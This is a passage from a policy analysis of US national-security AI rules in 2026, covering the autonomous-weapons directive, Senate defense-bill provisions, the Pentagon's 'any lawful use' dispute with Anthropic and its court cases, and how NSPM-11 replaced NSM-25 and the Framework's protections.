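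There is very little evidence of how the review works in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the department created the review, a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed it. The services may have avoided weapons that would trigger the review, or they may have found that everything they wanted was exempt. Since the 2023 reissue, the department has declined to give details, so outsiders do not know how many weapons it has approved, rejected or granted a waiver.

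As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it noted that the department had not directly denied doing so. The article interprets the directive as not currently authorizing such weapons. That is right only in the sense that none has automatic permission, since the senior review exists to decide whether to grant it. Just Security says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

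### Software that recommends targets

A program that suggests targets to a headquarters but fires nothing is probably outside the directive, because it is not a weapon system. The directive covers the weapon that carries out the strike, but if a person picked the target from the program's list, that weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. This is true even if the person looked at the entry for only a few seconds, because the department sets no minimum time or amount of information for choosing a target.

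This gap matters more as the software spreads. NOTUS wrote that Anthropic's model Claude had reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That pace raises questions about the quality of human review, although many people work on strikes in parallel, so the average is not the time anyone spent on each target. In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The military had labeled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Press reports citing US officials also blamed over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

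The civilian rules do not cover targeting programs, which are almost certainly part of national security systems. The Framework covered such programs, including those that estimate civilian casualties, until Trump rescinded the 2024 rules. Just Security recommended that the department use the pending update to state where AI that plans operations or proposes courses of action fits into its categories.

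### The missing update and Senator Gallego's letter

The update was due on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, so it is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it.

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. He asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He wanted to know how the department would prevent autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire, and how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for such weapons, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

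Gallego's least familiar argument was that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing a host country's civilians or soldiers, and that the country might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. Weak testing would then be a military problem as well as a humanitarian one. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS that he had received no reply, and no later reply appears to be public.

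Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that the drafters had meant the directive to adapt to new technology. But he wanted Congress to put the central role of human judgment into law.

### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the existing review into law. The department could then no longer end the review by rewriting or canceling its own directive, because it cannot repeal a statute. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Liang attributes the Senate's interest partly to unease about the administration's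 changes to military AI policy, including its dispute with Anthropic over safeguards against fully autonomous weapons.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI without such judgment. The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS pointed out that the draft still does not specify what human judgment would look like. Because the added requirements concern what a system must make possible, an operator could have all of those controls and still approve targets without thinking.

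The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The 2023 directive has no equivalent. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against a capable enemy. Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, making that task much harder.

The bill might also narrow the gap for targeting software. The committee largely followed a proposal by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. An apparent draft of that proposal (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) would require the defense secretary to categorize each autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" by the human judgment it needs to limit risks to troops and civilians. That wording would include a program that only recommends targets, unless an exemption applied. The House Armed Services Committee's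 version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it leaves more of the detail to the department.

None of this appears to be law yet. A Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes to pass, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee. In November, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on weapons technology and Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026).

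The Pentagon is preparing to field many more uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a 30 November memo that sets out plans for a new military command to start operating by October 2027. The memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation for the command.

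## What the Trump administration changed for national-security AI

The Trump administration replaced the civilian AI rules within three months of taking office, but it left NSM-25 in force for more than sixteen months. During that time, it changed military AI policy mainly through the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. A dispute over those contracts shaped NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced NSM-25.

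### The AI Action Plan and the survival of NSM-25

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a set of proposals for speeding up American AI development. The plan did not bind any agency. AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists the requests to agencies as "Recommended Policy Actions", and Trump needed separate orders to make any of them mandatory. He signed one that month to keep ideologically biased models out of government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

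The AI action plan proposed that the Defense Department set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, as DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) reported. It also proposed that the department refine its guidance on responsible and generative AI. According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, the plan's main proposal for the intelligence agencies was a common standard on AI assurance, or evidence that a system works as intended.

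The civilian testing body kept a national-security role under a new name. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House wanted the government to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quoted its reasoning that dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The White House also wanted CAISI to study Chinese models and join a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. MeriTalk said the program aimed to make AI easier to interpret, control and protect from attack.

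None of this replaced NSM-25. Biden had commissioned the memorandum through EO 14110, but revoking that order did not revoke the memorandum. Trump told officials to review actions taken under EO 14110, and they could have recommended withdrawing the memorandum, but nothing public appears to show that they did. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* said that NSM-25 governed national-security AI from 2024 until it was replaced. That is legally correct, but it doesn't show that agencies were still carrying out the Framework's assessments.

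### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause

In an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also launched seven projects, including AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from AI that does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended.

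Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. That wording covered the Framework's minimum practices, which came from a presidential memorandum. A department board cannot override the president, and the Framework reserved waivers for the Chief AI Officer. But Hegseth mentioned neither NSM-25 nor the Framework, and he told the department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with his own memorandum.

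AI companies usually have usage policies that prohibit certain uses of their products. Hegseth wanted models without such limits on lawful military applications, and gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what it allows.

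### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused the clause. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

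The restriction on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. The two sides therefore disagreed about a use the department could lawfully authorize.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them.

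Anthropic sued in two courts because the statutes have separate routes of appeal, and it got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused section 3252. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not dispute that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Lin also cited an email of 4 March, the day after the designation, in which a senior Pentagon official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". She stressed that the department could still choose whichever vendor it liked.

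The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk covered by the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, he had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. That concern applies to every large language model, so it does little to explain why the department singled out one supplier. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty.

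Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. In an article that day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to be public yet. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but under Lin's ruling the agencies that stopped using Claude on Trump's order acted unlawfully.

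The Pentagon has meanwhile turned to other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks.

### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending. It applies to the "national security enterprise", which the White House defines as the Defense Department, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems or "otherwise" has a national-security role. The Framework was narrower, covering only AI used as a component of a national security system.

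Section 2 sets out four "pillars". Under *adoption*, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Under *adaptation*, they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it. *Assurance* means systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump defined a controllable system as one whose operation people can monitor and correct. *Accountability* makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obeying the law. It also forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

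**Vendors' control over fielded systems.** The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. The rule matters most for AI that a company runs on its own servers, because the company could cut off access during an operation. On the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic had no such power over the models it had supplied to the military. But Trump's memorandum also covers the capability to "prevent use of" a system, and an agency could argue that a contractual ban on a particular use does that. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use".

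**Contract termination, section 3(b).** Trump ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. Agencies may do so for default, when the company has broken the contract, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants it. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant an exception of up to one year where national security requires it, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump did not say how many incidents make a pattern, or whether a refusal to sell for a certain purpose counts as one, so a company negotiating a contract cannot know how much it may safely refuse.

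Section 3(c) gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB 90 days to issue a new governance policy for the use of AI in these systems, with requirements for implementation and reporting. The policy had to be as consistent as possible with the civilian rules in M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

Section 3(d) required a classified annex on sensitive matters by the same date. The annex may contain limits on AI use, or exceptions to them, that the public cannot see.

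Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Trump did not name the Framework, but it is the obvious example of such guidance, since the Biden White House issued it to carry out NSM-25. The status of each department's own rules under the Framework is less clear. Section 3(e) directs agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that some older policies were to stay in effect until then.

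**Testing methods, section 5(f).** The Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national-security AI. Two White House officials would review the methods before publication, "where appropriate".

NSPM-11 does not mention CAISI, which had been the companies' main contact under NSM-25. Trump instead told defense, energy and intelligence officials to partner with willing companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. These partnerships are to include joint exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses.

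### What became of the Framework's protections

Most of the Framework's specific protections have no counterpart in the public text of NSPM-11.

| Protection in the Framework | Counterpart in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| No tracking people solely for exercising their rights; no unlawful suppression of speech | Partial: bans on censorship and on unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| No unlawful discrimination | Only a general duty to respect the Constitution and civil liberties |
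| No inferring emotions, or traits such as religion from biometric data | None |
| No casualty estimates without rigorous testing and trained oversight | General testing and reliability requirements only |
| No final immigration decisions by AI | None |
| No intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a warning | None |
| A human in critical steps of nuclear decisions | No specific rule; a general duty to respect the chain of command |
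| Impact assessment for high-impact AI, as the Framework defined it | None, unless the section 3(c) policy adds one |
| Testing before use | Partial: a general duty to test, and standard methods under section 5(f) |
| Operator training | A training curriculum for relevant staff |
| Notice and human review for federal staff | None |
| Annual inventory of high-impact uses | None, unless the section 3(c) policy adds one |
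| Internal civil-liberties oversight and a public count of waivers | None; commanders and agency heads are accountable |

Of the Framework's requirements, testing has the closest counterpart in NSPM-11, but the new tests have a narrower purpose. NSPM-11 requires tests of a system's security and function, including whether it is reliable, available and able to work with other systems. These tests do not include the Framework's checks for discrimination and unequal accuracy between groups, so a face-recognition model could run without interruption and resist every attack but still misidentify one group far more often than another.

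The ban on surveillance is also weaker than it looks because it covers only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". It does not address Anthropic's earlier question about lawful surveillance on a scale that only AI makes practical. The Framework's ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights also had a loophole, but it named a practice for agencies to avoid.

### A policy three months overdue

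The section 3(c) policy was due on 3 September 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public evidence that the committee and OMB have issued it. They may have finished it without announcing it, since Trump did not order them to publish it.

Trump rescinded the old rules on 5 June and allowed 90 days for the new ones, so even if the new rules had arrived on schedule, agencies would have had no government-wide minimum practices for AI in national security systems for three months. If the new rules do not exist, that gap has now lasted six months. Agencies must still obey the Constitution and statutes, and the Pentagon still has Directive 3000.09 and its 2020 ethical principles. None of these requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before it uses AI to compile a watchlist.

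A policy modeled closely on M-25-21 would restore some of the Framework's minimum practices, including impact assessments and monitoring. It could also give people a way to appeal decisions made with AI, which M-25-21 requires but the Framework did not offer the public. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses, so copying it in full would not bring back the nine bans. The words "to the extent appropriate" also let the drafters leave out appeals, public inventories or anything else they consider unsuited to secret work.

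The policy might not cover every tool either, because Section 3(c) concerns only AI in national security systems. The hiring tool on an unclassified CIA system, which neither M-24-10's practices nor the Framework covered, could still fall outside both sets of rules.

### Competing readings of the change

The White House presented NSPM-11 as removing an obstacle, saying in a fact sheet that NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and fostered "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The fact sheet did not explain how NSM-25 had caused agencies to depend on one vendor. Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed NSPM-11, calling its steps to modernize defense and intelligence institutions "meaningful".

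The Electronic Privacy Information Center took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It called the language on civil liberties lip service because the memorandum gives agencies little instruction on how to protect them. It also objected to Trump's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A presidential memorandum cannot limit those rights, but staff who follow its wording could overlook them.

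Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 weapons directive, saw "more continuity than change". In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that keeping humans responsible is the right approach to military AI and was also Biden's approach. He questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. He also asked how the country gains from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

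Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, interpreted the memorandum in the same piece as a response to the government's dependence on models it did not build and cannot replicate. In his reading, the government uses contracts, several competing suppliers and its own testing to gain some control over those models. He thought the new policy required both speed and safeguards, but added that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it.

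Horowitz is right about the general principles, which both presidents endorsed, and EPIC is right about the detail. Both memoranda hold commanders accountable, but the second gives them fewer specific instructions. It is harder to judge how much protection the public lost in practice, because there is little evidence that agencies had been following the Framework.

### Who should set the limits

Nguyen wrote that the Anthropic dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set limits on military and intelligence uses of AI.

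A company knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do, and can decline to sell it for a purpose it thinks the model cannot handle. But the limits it sets on use are fragile. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its restrictions depended on the Pentagon following the contract. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. One company's limit has little effect if the military can buy a similar model elsewhere.

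Anthropic's restrictions also face a democratic objection. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Few people would want a supplier to rule on individual operations, and Anthropic said that it had never tried to. A restriction that both sides agree on in advance is also easier to plan around than a veto during a battle.

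The executive has the strongest claim to run operations, since voters elect the president and commanders answer to him, but it is less suited to setting its own outer limits. "Any lawful use" depends on what officials decide is lawful, often in secret, and officials can change or waive much of what restrains them, as when Trump ended the Framework with a single sentence.

Courts can correct some abuses, but the two rulings in the Anthropic cases decided only how the government may treat a company that objects to military uses of AI. They left open whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Judges are also reluctant to intervene in wartime. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, citing the danger of "judicial management" of military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic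 PBC v. United States Department of War*. A person whom an AI system wrongly flags has less chance of a remedy than Anthropic did, because secrecy may keep the error hidden and NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable in court.

Nguyen argued that the authority belongs with Congress, and wanted it to write the revised weapons rules, the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Horowitz also wanted Congress to stay closely involved through the annual defense bill, though he noted concerns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by its rules. Legislation has clear advantages, because it would apply to every supplier and a later president could not rescind it by memorandum. But a law that merely banned "unlawful" surveillance would repeat the weakness in NSPM-11. Congress would have to decide which kinds of AI surveillance to ban, including some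 that are now legal.
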